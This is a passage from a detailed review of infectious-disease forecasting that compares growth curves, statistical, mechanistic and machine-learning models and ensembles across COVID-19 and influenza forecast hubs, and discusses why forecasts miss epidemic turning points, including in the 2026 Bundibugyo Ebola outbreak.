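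The group compared absolute errors, so the result also doesn't show whether the model's ranges were accurate. In the group's first tests, in spring 2020, the ranges were much too narrow. The model stops working when a country changes its rules for detecting cases, as happened after the Omicron wave. The group then has to suspend its forecasts until it has some weeks of consistent counts. UPC, the group's university in Barcelona, publishes weekly Gompertz forecasts of cases in Catalonia, but only during a wave, because counts are too noisy when little virus is circulating.

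Comparing the curve with learned models in the same hub is harder. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* covers 181,851 forecasts from 47 of the hub's models over two years, but it sorts the models into agent-based (simulating individual people), mechanistic (describing transmission), semi-mechanistic, statistical and other. Neither growth curves nor learned models have their own category, so a Gompertz curve and a neural network could easily be grouped together.

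Raw scores differed between categories of model, but little systematic difference remained after adjusting for country, date, epidemic phase and forecast horizon. Some kinds of model had apparently been used for easier forecasts than others. Models that forecast a single place did slightly better than models that covered several, though the evidence for this was weak.

### Why the ensemble was hard to beat

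The hub's ensemble gave every model equal weight. Until July 2021, it took the mean of the models' values at each quantile, and after that the median. The organisers switched because one extreme forecast could distort the mean. Suppose four models put the upper end of their 95% range at 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 50,000 cases. The median is 1,050, but the mean is 13,250, which is too high to be useful for planning.

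Sherratt and colleagues later rebuilt both kinds of ensemble for the whole year. The table shows the ensembles' average scores relative to persistence, where lower is better.

| Horizon | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 weeks | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

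For cases, the two were about equally good up to two weeks ahead, and at four weeks the mean was worse than persistence. For deaths, the mean was worse than persistence at every horizon except the longest. Weighting the models by their past scores made little difference to the median.

The hub's published ensemble had a better relative WIS than 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. Its advantage over persistence shrank faster with forecast horizon for cases than for deaths. In a typical country, its relative WIS rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, and from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection usually leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing both stay stable. Deaths follow infections after a long and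 variable delay, which smooths out sudden changes.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a smaller ensemble of good models would have done better. They built ensembles from many different combinations of models, using forecasts that teams had submitted for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble from two models to four, and with few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat persistence. Larger ensembles also performed more consistently, so the choice of models mattered less.

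They then picked the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. On average, these selected ensembles were about as good as the ensemble of all the models, and they were often worse at forecasting deaths. Scores from the previous four weeks seem to be a poor guide to how well a model will do next. The comparison is a useful check on the adaptive ensembles described earlier because it used forecasts that teams had submitted in real time.

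Becker and colleagues also found no clear gain from mixing types of model. The combination that helped in Spain used two groups of models with opposite biases. A hub with a dozen independent teams probably already has forecasts both above and below the outcome, whatever types of model the teams use.

### From cases to hospital admissions

The US hubs no longer provide this kind of evidence on case counts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of state-level cases during the pandemic, but *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes its current target as new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. FluSight never used case counts. Until 2020, its teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. COVID-19 made that percentage hard to interpret because it causes similar symptoms and changed how often people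 go to a doctor. In the 2021–22 season, FluSight switched to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza.

Hospital admissions are in some ways a steadier target than cases because they depend less on whether people with mild symptoms get tested. Revisions to the reported figures were also small. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 94% of updates in the first season and 83% in the second changed a state's weekly figure by fewer than 10 admissions, though 10 admissions could be a large share of a small state's total. Admissions also follow infections by a variable delay, so some of the smoothing that helps death forecasts should help here too.

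Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2022, so a machine-learning model trained on this series alone had almost no data. The short record would not have affected a growth curve, which needs only the current wave. But FluSight's evaluations have no category for growth curves. Under the rules CDC used in 2023–24, a growth curve would count as statistical, because that category includes every model without mechanistic or machine-learning components. The hub's results on admissions therefore compare machine-learning models with persistence, simple statistical models and transmission models, but not with growth curves specifically. Growth curves might also rank differently on cases than on admissions.

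#### Scores on a logarithmic scale

Newer FluSight evaluations score the logarithms of the counts, which can change the models' ranking a great deal. Suppose a model forecasts 100 admissions at the start of a wave and there are 200, then forecasts 10,000 near the peak and there are 8,000. In admissions, the second miss is 20 times as large as the first. On a natural logarithmic scale, the first miss is 0.69 and the second is 0.22, so the early miss counts about three times as much. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* found that taking logarithms changed the models' rankings in the European hub, whether the comparison was by date, place or target.

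In FluSight's 2022–23 season, the mechanistic model JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the ordinary scale, the worst of all 18 models. On the logarithmic scale it scored 0.82, which put it sixth. It probably made some very large absolute errors but had reasonable relative errors most of the time. The top five models were the same on both scales.

The right scale depends on how the forecast will be used. A national planner who needs to know how many beds to find should care about admissions, while officials in a small state who want early warning should care more about growth.

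### FluSight from 2021 to 2023

In the first season with the new target, 5 of the 21 models that teams submitted beat the persistence baseline. The next season, 11 of 16 did. The totals are 6 of 23 and 12 of 18 if they include the baseline itself and FluSight's own ensemble, which beat the baseline in both seasons. The table groups the submitted models by the type given in the published evaluation and shows medians calculated from that evaluation's scores on the ordinary scale.

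| Type | 2021–22, median relative WIS (best) | Beat the baseline | 2022–23, median relative WIS (best) | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 1.39 (0.74) | 2 of 11 | 0.89 (0.67) | 4 of 6 |
| Mechanistic | 1.02 (0.83) | 1 of 3 | 0.70 (0.61) | 2 of 3 |
| Ensemble of several models | 1.08 (0.85) | 2 of 7 | 0.83 (0.80) | 3 of 5 |
| Machine learning | – | – | 0.86 (0.73) | 2 of 2 |

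Of the two machine-learning entries in 2022–23, MIGHTE-Nsemble scored 0.73 and VTSanghani-ExogModel scored 0.98, barely better than persistence. MIGHTE-Nsemble is itself an ensemble and includes statistical components. Another team's random forest scored 0.91 in the first season and 0.82 in the second, but the evaluation lists it as an ensemble.

CMU-TimeSeries, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only submitted model to do better than FluSight's ensemble in both seasons, scoring 0.74 and 0.67 against the ensemble's 0.82 and 0.77. The evaluation's list of methods includes a basic quantile autoregression, which predicts each quantile from recent values, and this appears to be the Carnegie Mellon model. A model of this kind is among the simplest that can beat persistence.

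Persistence, which forecasts no change, was much easier to beat in the second season, probably because admissions rose and fell more sharply. The 2021–22 season had two low waves, and admissions often stayed fairly level. In 2022–23 they climbed steeply through October and November to a peak of 26,600 a week in early December, then fell quickly.

The ensemble's 95% ranges contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In its worst week, in November 2022, the one-week ranges contained only 29%. Its scores varied less from state to state than those of individual models. In 2022–23, individual models' relative weighted interval scores (WIS, where lower is better) in single states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35, while the ensemble's ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. For a state health department that can't tell in advance which model will suit it, the ensemble's consistency may be worth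 more than a slightly better average score.

### UMass-flusion

In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the machine-learning model UMass-flusion performed best of the 28 submitted models and was the only one to beat the ensemble. The baseline beat nine of the submitted models.

UMass-flusion came from a team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the software company JMP. It averages two boosted-tree models with different inputs and a Bayesian autoregression. Its developers' main problem was the lack of past data. At the start of the season, the admissions series contained just one winter with a normal influenza pattern. Excluding the summer, this gave them 31 weeks of data for 53 places (the states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole), or about 1,640 observations. Because these all came from the same winter, the waves they recorded varied little in timing or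 height.

The team therefore also trained the trees on two older measures of influenza. One is the rate of laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions at selected hospitals, from a network called FluSurv-NET. The network missed more patients in earlier seasons than in later ones, so the team scaled up each season's rates using CDC's annual estimates of the true number of hospitalisations. The other, ILI+, estimates the percentage of visits due to influenza by multiplying the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness by the share of influenza tests that came back positive.

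The team used the older measures only as historical data. During the season, the model received new data only on admissions, so the team did not have to handle several sources that arrive at different times and are revised differently. The team also left out the pandemic influenza seasons of 2008–09 and 2009–10 and the two COVID-19 seasons in which influenza nearly disappeared. The boosted trees did not train on summer data either.

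To find out what had made the difference, the developers ran ablation studies, changing or removing parts of the design and scoring the result again. *Flusion* attributes most of the model's success to boosted trees that learned jointly from several measures and many locations. This makes sense, since ten more winters of data add waves that started early, peaked late or stayed small. Another group that season also used older influenza data, but to estimate what hospital admissions would have been in earlier years. The *Flusion* team finds the success of both approaches promising.

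The ablation studies have the usual weakness of retrospective tests, since the team ran them on a season whose outcome it already knew and in which its model had done well. The model's first-place finish doesn't have that weakness, but it covers only one season.

### Google's model and the 2025–26 season

In 2024–25, a few individual models again beat the ensemble. The Carnegie Mellon Delphi Group's *season summary 2025* reports that PSI-PROF had the best mean WIS, 128.6, compared with 139.7 for CMU-TimeSeries and 140.8 for the ensemble. PSI-PROF came from the same team as PSI-DICE, a mechanistic model that had beaten the baseline in both of the first two seasons. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH had the lowest MAE for the median forecast, 187.4 against the ensemble's 196.6. These leads over the ensemble are small, at 5% to 9%, and the model that came first depended on the measure.

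The field was much larger the next winter. For 2025–26, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports 53 models from 34 teams, and 39 of the models had enough forecasts to be evaluated. The ensemble ranked seventh of the 39 and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Relative to the size of the field, its rank was slightly better than in 2022–23, when it came fifth of 18.

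The season was moderate in severity, and admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. Neither the ensemble's 50% ranges nor its 95% ranges captured the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January. CDC had reported a similar problem two years earlier, when the ensemble's 50% range missed the rise in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024.

Google took first place, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published its evaluation. The entry was probably Google_SAI-FluEns, which CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists for the team Google Science AI. The Delphi Group's scoring pages also include a second Google model, FluBoostQR. Judging by their names, FluEns is an ensemble and FluBoostQR uses boosted trees for quantile regression, as UMass-flusion does.

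Google may have built the winning model with ERA, its AI system for writing scientific software. ERA writes forecasting programs, scores them and keeps improving the better ones. Its developers tested it on the US COVID-19 hub's task, rerunning it for each forecasting period to optimise and select a model. That test was retrospective and used data as they stood on 1 May 2025. If ERA used later corrections to data from earlier weeks, it had an advantage over the hub's teams, who had to forecast from first reports. The influenza result does not have this problem, because Google had to submit its forecasts during the season.

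If ERA did produce the winner, the winner is hard to classify as either a learned model or a simple one. A system like ERA searches over many programs, and the best one could be a set of boosted trees, an autoregression or an average of several methods, so part of the learning would be in choosing the method. Because the search tries so many programs, it could also pick one that did well on past weeks by luck, so the real-time season is much better evidence for the system than any score on old data.

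### Ten seasons by model type

Two learned models have won recent FluSight seasons, though one might be better described as a product of automated search. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to whether learned models have improved as a class. It covers ten seasons, six with influenza-like illness as the target (2014–15 to 2019–20) and four with hospital admissions (2021–22 to 2024–25), and groups the forecasts into types that include statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models.

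No type of model consistently did best. In the six earlier seasons, statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning models. In the four seasons with admissions forecasts, Hines and colleagues found no consistent differences between types. The ensembles did better overall, and FluSight's own ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. The analysis ends before 2025–26 and so excludes Google's win, but one more win would not change the overall result for that class of models.

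The two periods used different scores. Forecasts of influenza-like illness were judged by the exponentiated logarithmic score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the observed outcomes. If those probabilities were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 over three weeks, the score is the cube root of 0.008, or 0.2. Higher scores are better. For admissions, Hines and colleagues used the relative WIS on a logarithmic scale. They tested for differences between types within each period, so the change of score doesn't affect those tests, but it makes it harder to say how much the learned models have caught up.

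The lack of a consistent difference may also reflect the small number of models. Hines and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether one group ranked higher or lower than chance would explain. In the published table for 2022–23, two of the 16 submitted models count as machine learning. A test comparing those two with the other 14 would reach the usual 5% threshold only if they finished first and second or first and third, or in the matching places at the bottom. They finished fourth and eleventh. A test on a single season could easily miss a modest advantage for machine-learning models.

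It is also unclear which models count as learned. In 2023–24, CDC sorted models by looking for words in the teams' descriptions, and "Bayesian", "lstm" or "random forest" put a model in the machine-learning category. By this rule, a Bayesian autoregression with a handful of parameters would count as machine learning. The labels are also unstable. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH appears as statistical in the 2022–23 table, yet the COVID-19 model from the same family calculates new infections from past ones and the reproduction number, which would make it mechanistic under the 2023–24 rule. A model's method can also change while its name stays the same. The Delphi Group describes CMU-TimeSeries as a moving target that has changed several times, and by 2024–25 it was a combination of models with weights that could differ from state to state.

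The evidence from the COVID-19 hub agrees with that from the ten influenza seasons. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists three of the hub's top individual models: a pooled autoregression, a set of boosted trees and a model that calculates infections from the reproduction number. The first two come from the University of Massachusetts team behind UMass-flusion. Since one team got both a simple statistical model and a machine-learning model near the top, its skill in preparing data and setting up the forecasts may matter as much as the type of model.

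Hines and colleagues found that teams that had taken part in FluSight for more years tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice could explain this, since a team that sees its scores every year can fix what went wrong. But teams whose models do badly may also be more likely to leave, in which case the experienced teams would be more accurate on average even if none of them had improved.

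## Why turning points are missed

Forecasts tend to be worst when new cases change direction, and those are the weeks when hospitals most need them. In the Spanish comparison, the growth curves' forecasts were far too low once Omicron began to spread rapidly, and CDC's influenza ensemble missed both the rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. One cause is that an epidemic's early counts contain very little information about when it will peak. Another is that a new wave often starts for a reason that past counts don't reflect, such as a new variant or a change of policy.

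### Two epidemics that look alike on day 20

Suppose two epidemics follow logistic curves. Both start with 10 cases and have a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but one has a final size of 10,000 and the other 40,000. On day 20 their cumulative case counts are about 518 and 539, a gap of 4%. The smaller epidemic peaks near day 35 with 500 new cases a day, and the larger near day 41 with 2,000.

In the logistic equation, the final size K appears only in the factor 1 − C/K, which slows growth. On day 20 this factor is 0.95 for the smaller epidemic and 0.99 for the larger. To tell them apart, a forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within a few percent from daily counts that reporting alone can change by 20%.

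The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate and the starting count, which makes the task harder. For the first 20 days, a logistic curve with a starting count of 10.3 cases, a growth rate of 0.1965 a day and a final size of 40,000 stays within three cases of the smaller epidemic's total. The table shows daily new cases for all three curves.

| Day | Final size 10,000, growth 0.2 | Final size 40,000, growth 0.2 | Final size 40,000, growth 0.1965 |
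|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 106 | 101 |
| 25 | 225 | 276 | 257 |
| 30 | 410 | 666 | 616 |
| 35 | 499 | 1,351 | 1,259 |

A change of less than 2% in the growth rate can make the early case counts of two epidemics look alike even when their final sizes differ fourfold. The counts are clearly different by day 30, but the smaller epidemic is then only five days from its peak.

A learned model has the same difficulty. Its 14-day input would be almost the same for each epidemic, and so would its forecasts. It may have learned from earlier waves which final sizes are common, but this helps only if the new wave resembles those waves.

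### A lockdown close to the threshold

Government measures add another difficulty, which *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies with a model of Spain's first lockdown. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q, and some leave, at rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop following the rules. Eventually, a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remains exposed. If each infected person would have infected R₀ others without a lockdown, that number eventually falls to R₀p/(p + q).

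The effect of a fall in transmission depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. If it drops below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it stays above 1, growth slows and then continues exponentially at a lower rate until the epidemic runs short of susceptible people. The curve of cases bends in both situations, so a forecaster who extends the bend to a peak may be mistaking slower growth for a turning point.

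When there is a peak, it comes this many days after the lockdown begins:

t = 1/(p + q) × ln[ βq / (ρ(p + q) − βp) ]

Here β is the infection rate and ρ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Castro and colleagues' typical estimates for Spain were β = 0.425, q = 0.062, ρ = 0.021 and p = 0.007. With the first three values fixed, small changes in p lead to very different predicted peaks.

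| Share of confined people who leave confinement each day | Day of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 87 |
| 0.4% | No peak |

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020 with a Bayesian method, which gives a probability to every combination of parameters that the data allow. The lockdown produced a peak in 26% of the fitted epidemics and only slowed growth in the rest. At one end of the 95% range the curve flattened, and at the other it kept growing exponentially.

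Active cases did peak, around 18 April, but that doesn't make the 26% a bad forecast. On 30 March, the day after the data ended, the government also closed all non-essential businesses, which Castro and colleagues think may have played an important part. A forecast based on counts up to 29 March could not have included the effect of that closure.

The end of the wave was not much easier to forecast after the peak. Forecasts using data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months for the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000. In the fits around the peak, the most likely forecast matched the data for about two weeks before diverging.

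Better data would help only up to a point. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic with no reporting noise, using parameters under which the lockdown fails. Their fit to the growing phase still gave a wide range of possible futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown succeeds. More days of data did not always narrow the range. Liyanage and colleagues proved that perfect data determine a curve's parameters, but their proof assumes that the forecaster knows the counts are perfect. A statistical fit has to allow for noise, which leaves many slightly different curves possible.

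The 26% figure may be unreliable. With ρ = 0.021, people stay infectious for about 48 days on average and R₀ is about 20, far above the usual estimates for the virus in early 2020. The fit probably reflects how long the health ministry took to list a case as recovered. The argument about the threshold doesn't depend on these values, though, and applies whenever measures leave an epidemic close to the line between slow growth and slow decline.

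### The Bundibugyo virus outbreak of 2026

A current outbreak shows how badly a well-fitting curve can miss a peak. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus. Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth curves to 21 of the cumulative counts from those two months.

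Mwenebitu and colleagues compared four curves. The Gompertz had the lowest AICc, and the Richards curve was almost identical to it. The researchers had required the Richards shape parameter s to be at least 0.01, to exclude solutions they considered biologically implausible, and the fit stopped at that limit. When they removed the limit, s fell to about −0.66.

| Curve | RMSE (cases) | Final size |
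|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 55.9 | 2,435 |
| Richards, s at least 0.01 | 34.4 | 3,486 |
| Gompertz | 34.1 | 3,512 |
| Richards, s free | 18.9 | More than 24,000 |

Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that the data up to 14 July do not determine the final size. By the formula they used, the free Richards curve would have an AICc of about 197, compared with 218 for the Gompertz curve. The Richards curve, with a final size seven times as large, would therefore have ranked well ahead. AICc exaggerates such differences when curves are fitted to running totals, but the gap still shows how much the ranking depended on the limit on s.

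They then extended the logistic and Gompertz curves by six months as planning scenarios, and added a third scenario, a straight line at the recent pace of 47.6 cases a day. The World Health Organization later reported 4,665 confirmed cases by 12 August (*Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), 8,728 by 6 October (October bulletin) and 12,550 by 2 December (December bulletin).

| Date of the projection | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Confirmed cases, with date |
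|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 2,388 | 2,898 | 3,550 | 4,665 (12 August) |
| 14 October 2026 | 2,434 | 3,428 | 6,456 | 8,728 (6 October) |
| 14 January 2027 | 2,435 | 3,508 | 10,839 | 12,550 (2 December) |

Every count in the last column was recorded before the date being forecast, so the actual errors are larger than they appear. The Gompertz curve implied 825 new cases in the month after 14 July, and there were at least 2,592. Its 95% range for January 2027 had an upper limit of 4,110 cases, but the outbreak had passed that number by 12 August. Like the bootstrap ranges described earlier, this range did not account for the chance that the curve had the wrong shape.

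The fitted Gompertz curve had new cases peaking around 26 June, at about 44 a day. But there were 579 new cases in the week of 3 to 9 August, or about 83 a day, the highest weekly number up to then. The total rose even faster, by an average of about 626 cases a week from 14 July to 12 August, probably partly because some cases were added late. It has since grown by about 470 to 570 cases a week, and neither the logistic nor the Gompertz curve can produce such a long plateau in new cases.

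The free Richards curve may have been closer. With s = −0.66, it puts the peak in new cases at about 20% of the final size, here a total somewhat above 4,700. The actual total was 4,665 just after the August record. The agreement could be luck, since the fit was based on only a slight bend in 21 points.

Earlier forecasts from the Gompertz curve had also been too low. Mwenebitu and colleagues refitted the curve to the data up to reports 39, 44, 50 and 55, and their forecasts of the total in report 61, on 14 July, were too low by 27%, 22%, 12% and 6%. The published counts also allow the last three to be compared with a simpler forecast, which assumes that the outbreak continues at its latest daily pace.

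| Last report used | Days ahead | Gompertz, error on total | Gompertz, error on new cases | Latest pace, error on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 17 | −22% | −57% | −7% |
| 50 | 11 | −12% | −46% | −4% |
| 55 | 6 | −6% | −42% | +2% |

The simple forecast was more accurate in every check. But the checks all use the same outcome, as Mwenebitu and colleagues note of their own four, so together they amount to little more than one test. The later counts are a better test, and the growth curves failed that too.

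Geography may explain part of the failure. The outbreak had reached 45 health zones by 14 July and 69 by 2 December. WHO's October bulletin describes an epidemic that was slowing in some areas and still growing in others. A national curve adds these local outbreaks together, so its July bend may have come from slowing in the first affected zones, when outbreaks had barely started in the zones that would produce the later cases.

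In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) ran CDC's transmission model for three months rather than trying to find the peak from the counts. They varied their assumptions about how many people had already died and how many patients would be isolated. With 50 deaths by 24 May and 70% of patients isolated, about one simulation in 20 exceeded 10,000 cases. The 5,794 cases WHO reported by 26 August fit that scenario but don't confirm it, because other combinations of deaths and isolation could have led to the same count. A health agency can still use a probability that depends on isolation, because it can change how many patients are isolated.

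### New waves and identical histories

The Bundibugyo curves failed within a single national wave. A single growth curve also fails when a second wave follows, because it can describe only one wave. Sub-epidemic models do better on complicated epidemics. For mpox in Germany, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the top-ranked version of one such model had a mean absolute error 59% to 73% below ARIMA's. But even these models cannot forecast a wave that a new variant starts.

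Machine-learning models can forecast a second rise, but only if their inputs contain signs of it. Suppose two regions have had the same counts for the past 14 days, ending at 1,000 cases a day. A more contagious variant has just reached the first region, and cases there will double in two weeks. In the second, the government is about to close schools, and cases will halve in that time. A model that uses only these counts must give both regions the same forecast. If both outcomes were equally common in its training data and it was trained to minimise squared error, it will forecast 1,250, the average of 2,000 and 500, which is wrong for both regions.

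More parameters or better training can't separate the two regions, because the difference between them is missing from the input. An extra input could help if the training data include earlier variants or school closures and the new information arrives in time. The variant data in Osthus and colleagues' strongest models did not arrive in time. Epidemics also provide few examples to learn from. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) lists changing strains and vaccination rates among the main difficulties of that season, and reports only two usable past seasons of US hospital data.

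### 9.7 million forecasts of US cases

The largest test of real-time case forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson, 2024) covers about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted from August 2020 to December 2021. The teams forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead for counties, states and the whole country.

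While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the actual case counts. Even the hub's ensemble, usually its most reliable forecast, missed more than half of the states' counts with its one-week-ahead ranges in November 2020. After repeated failures of this kind, CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, the counts in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% range at every horizon.

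In several of these periods, the ensemble correctly forecast a possible or probable increase, but a much slower one than the increase that followed. Few individual models had a better relative WIS than the persistence baseline, which forecasts no change. Only seven did on state forecasts, and 11 did on national forecasts.

The evaluation sorted weeks by the reproduction number, which shows whether infections are growing or shrinking. Most models scored best in weeks near a peak or a trough and worst while cases were rising or falling. Turning points can still be hard to forecast despite these scores. Counts change little from week to week near a peak, so a forecast close to the latest count is nearly right. The errors from misjudging a turning point show up in the steep weeks after it.

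Persistence forecasts no change even in the steep weeks, yet it beat many of the teams then. Johansson attributes this to the wide ranges around its forecasts. The teams' models were overconfident at most times, especially during rapid changes. The results were essentially the same without the weeks whose counts health authorities later revised, so bad data do not seem to explain them. Only three of the 26 models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. This fits the argument about missing information, but the evaluation does not show that those three did better.

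### Germany's late peak

*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluates recent models on steadier data. A German forecasting hub used eight models to forecast consultations for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Because recent figures were incomplete, the hub first estimated their final values, a step known as nowcasting, and the models forecast from those estimates.

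Most of the models beat simple benchmarks, and their forecast ranges were about right overall, but anticipating the peak was much harder. Many models forecast curves that were too flat and turned down too early. They predicted that severe infections would start to decline in late January, but the decline started in mid-February. The ensemble's forecasts were among the best but, unlike in earlier projects of this kind, did not consistently beat those of the individual models.

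A model can score well on average and still miss the peak, because the peak lasts only a few weeks. If its 95% prediction intervals miss the reported count only in the two weeks around the peak of a 30-week season, their coverage is still 93%.

Averaging over past winters could explain the flat curves, though Schienle's evaluation doesn't test this. Suppose a model has learned from three winters that peaked at 400 cases a week, in weeks 3, 5 and 7, with counts halving for each week before or after the peak. Their average is 175 cases in week 3, 200 in week 5 and 175 in week 7, so its highest point is half the height of any real peak and the wave looks much broader. Such an average also turns down too early in a winter that peaks later than usual.

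In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle tested a seasonal statistical model, gradient boosting and a neural network on past German data. The forecast ranges were reliable up to four weeks ahead, but the models had trouble with a season that had two peaks.

Models can also miss a peak by overestimating it. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes a model that finds growing, shrinking and repeating patterns in recent data and extends them. The paper reports that in Canada's 2024–25 season for RSV, a common respiratory virus, the model overestimated the peak but beat every competitor in most of the weeks after it. A model that extends the recent trend tends to overshoot at a peak, while one that relies on average seasons tends to flatten it.

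One response is to choose models by how well they forecast peaks. *Machine learning forecasts for seasonal epidemic peaks* does this, arguing that the model with the lowest average weekly error is not necessarily the best at forecasting a peak's timing or height. This is sensible for a hospital planning for its busiest week. But a ten-year record contains 520 weeks and only ten annual peaks, so luck will influence the choice more than if models were chosen by average weekly error.

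### Wastewater, searches and other early signals

If the case counts lack information about the next turn, other data might supply it. People with symptoms may search the internet, answer surveys or visit a doctor before a positive test reaches the health authority. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested this on 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their basic model forecast each quantile of the case rate a days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier:

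q(Yₜ₊ₐ) = α + β₀Yₜ + β₁Yₜ₋₇ + β₂Yₜ₋₁₄

They then added the same three values of one signal, X, such as the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms:

q(Yₜ₊ₐ) = α + β₀Yₜ + β₁Yₜ₋₇ + β₂Yₜ₋₁₄ + γ₀Xₜ + γ₁Xₜ₋₇ + γ₂Xₜ₋₁₄

Three of the five signals came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey that asked whether people knew someone ill nearby, and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste. On average, every signal improved the forecasts, and random noise in place of the signals did not. The gains were modest, with the best models reducing WIS relative to the persistence baseline by about 20% at the shorter horizons and about 10% three weeks ahead. Part of that reduction came from the basic model rather than the signals.

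Adding signals such as claims data improved forecasts mostly while cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, the models with claims data often did worse than the basic model, and the signals led cases less clearly. With or without a signal, the median forecast tended to be too low during rises and too high during declines.

Google searches were the only signal that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, but they were also tested the least realistically. McDonald and colleagues used the version of every other signal that was available on the forecast date, but treated the search data as available immediately, although Google published them at least a week late in 2020. They argue that the delay was avoidable. The search data also covered only about 105 of the 306 regions on an average day.

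When McDonald and colleagues repeated the test with the final data, the scores improved by up to 10% and the ranking of the signals changed.

Case counts can give early warning of hospital admissions, but in California and Massachusetts they ran only slightly ahead of admissions. For those states, *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that using recent cases did not consistently improve any model's forecasts of admissions.

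Wastewater contains virus from people who have no symptoms or never take a test, so wastewater data don't depend on who seeks care. CDC notes that they may also show changes in trends earlier than other data. But according to Johansson, attempts to estimate case counts from wastewater and clinical data together have had mixed results.

Reporting delays and the time needed to confirm a trend can use up a signal's lead over reported cases, so that analysts recognise a peak only after it has passed. Suppose the virus in wastewater peaks seven days before reported cases do, laboratories publish the results after four days, and an analyst needs a week of falling values to be confident that the fall is not noise. The analyst will then recognise the peak four days after cases have peaked. With case counts that arrive after one day and the same week of waiting, it would take eight days. The wastewater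 signal saves four days, which a hospital might well find useful.

### Wider ranges

Forecasters who can't predict a turning point can at least allow for one in their forecasts. The table compares three forecasts made when the latest weekly count is 1,000, each with a median and a 95% range. The last two columns give the WIS (lower is better) if cases double or barely change.

| Forecast | Median | 95% range | WIS if the count is 2,000 | WIS if the count is 1,050 |
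|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, narrow range | 1,000 | 800–1,200 | 873 | 23 |
| Flat, wide range | 1,000 | 100–1,900 | 430 | 47 |
| Rising, narrow range | 1,300 | 1,100–1,500 | 573 | 123 |

If cases double, the flat forecast with a wide range scores better than the rising forecast, although its median is further from the outcome. Persistence beat many teams' models this way in the steep weeks of the US waves. In a quiet week, the wide range worsens the flat forecast's score from 23 to 47. The flat forecast with the wider range has a better average score than the one with the narrower range if cases double more often than about once in 20 weeks.

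The wider range shows a hospital that a surge is possible, which the narrow range does not. It doesn't help the hospital decide how many nurses it needs, though, because 100 and 1,900 cases call for very different plans. Combining models that disagree into an ensemble can widen the ranges somewhat, but the hub's ensemble ranges were still far too narrow during the US waves. The ensemble's models had similar data and mostly left out changes in behaviour, so they could all be wrong at the same time.

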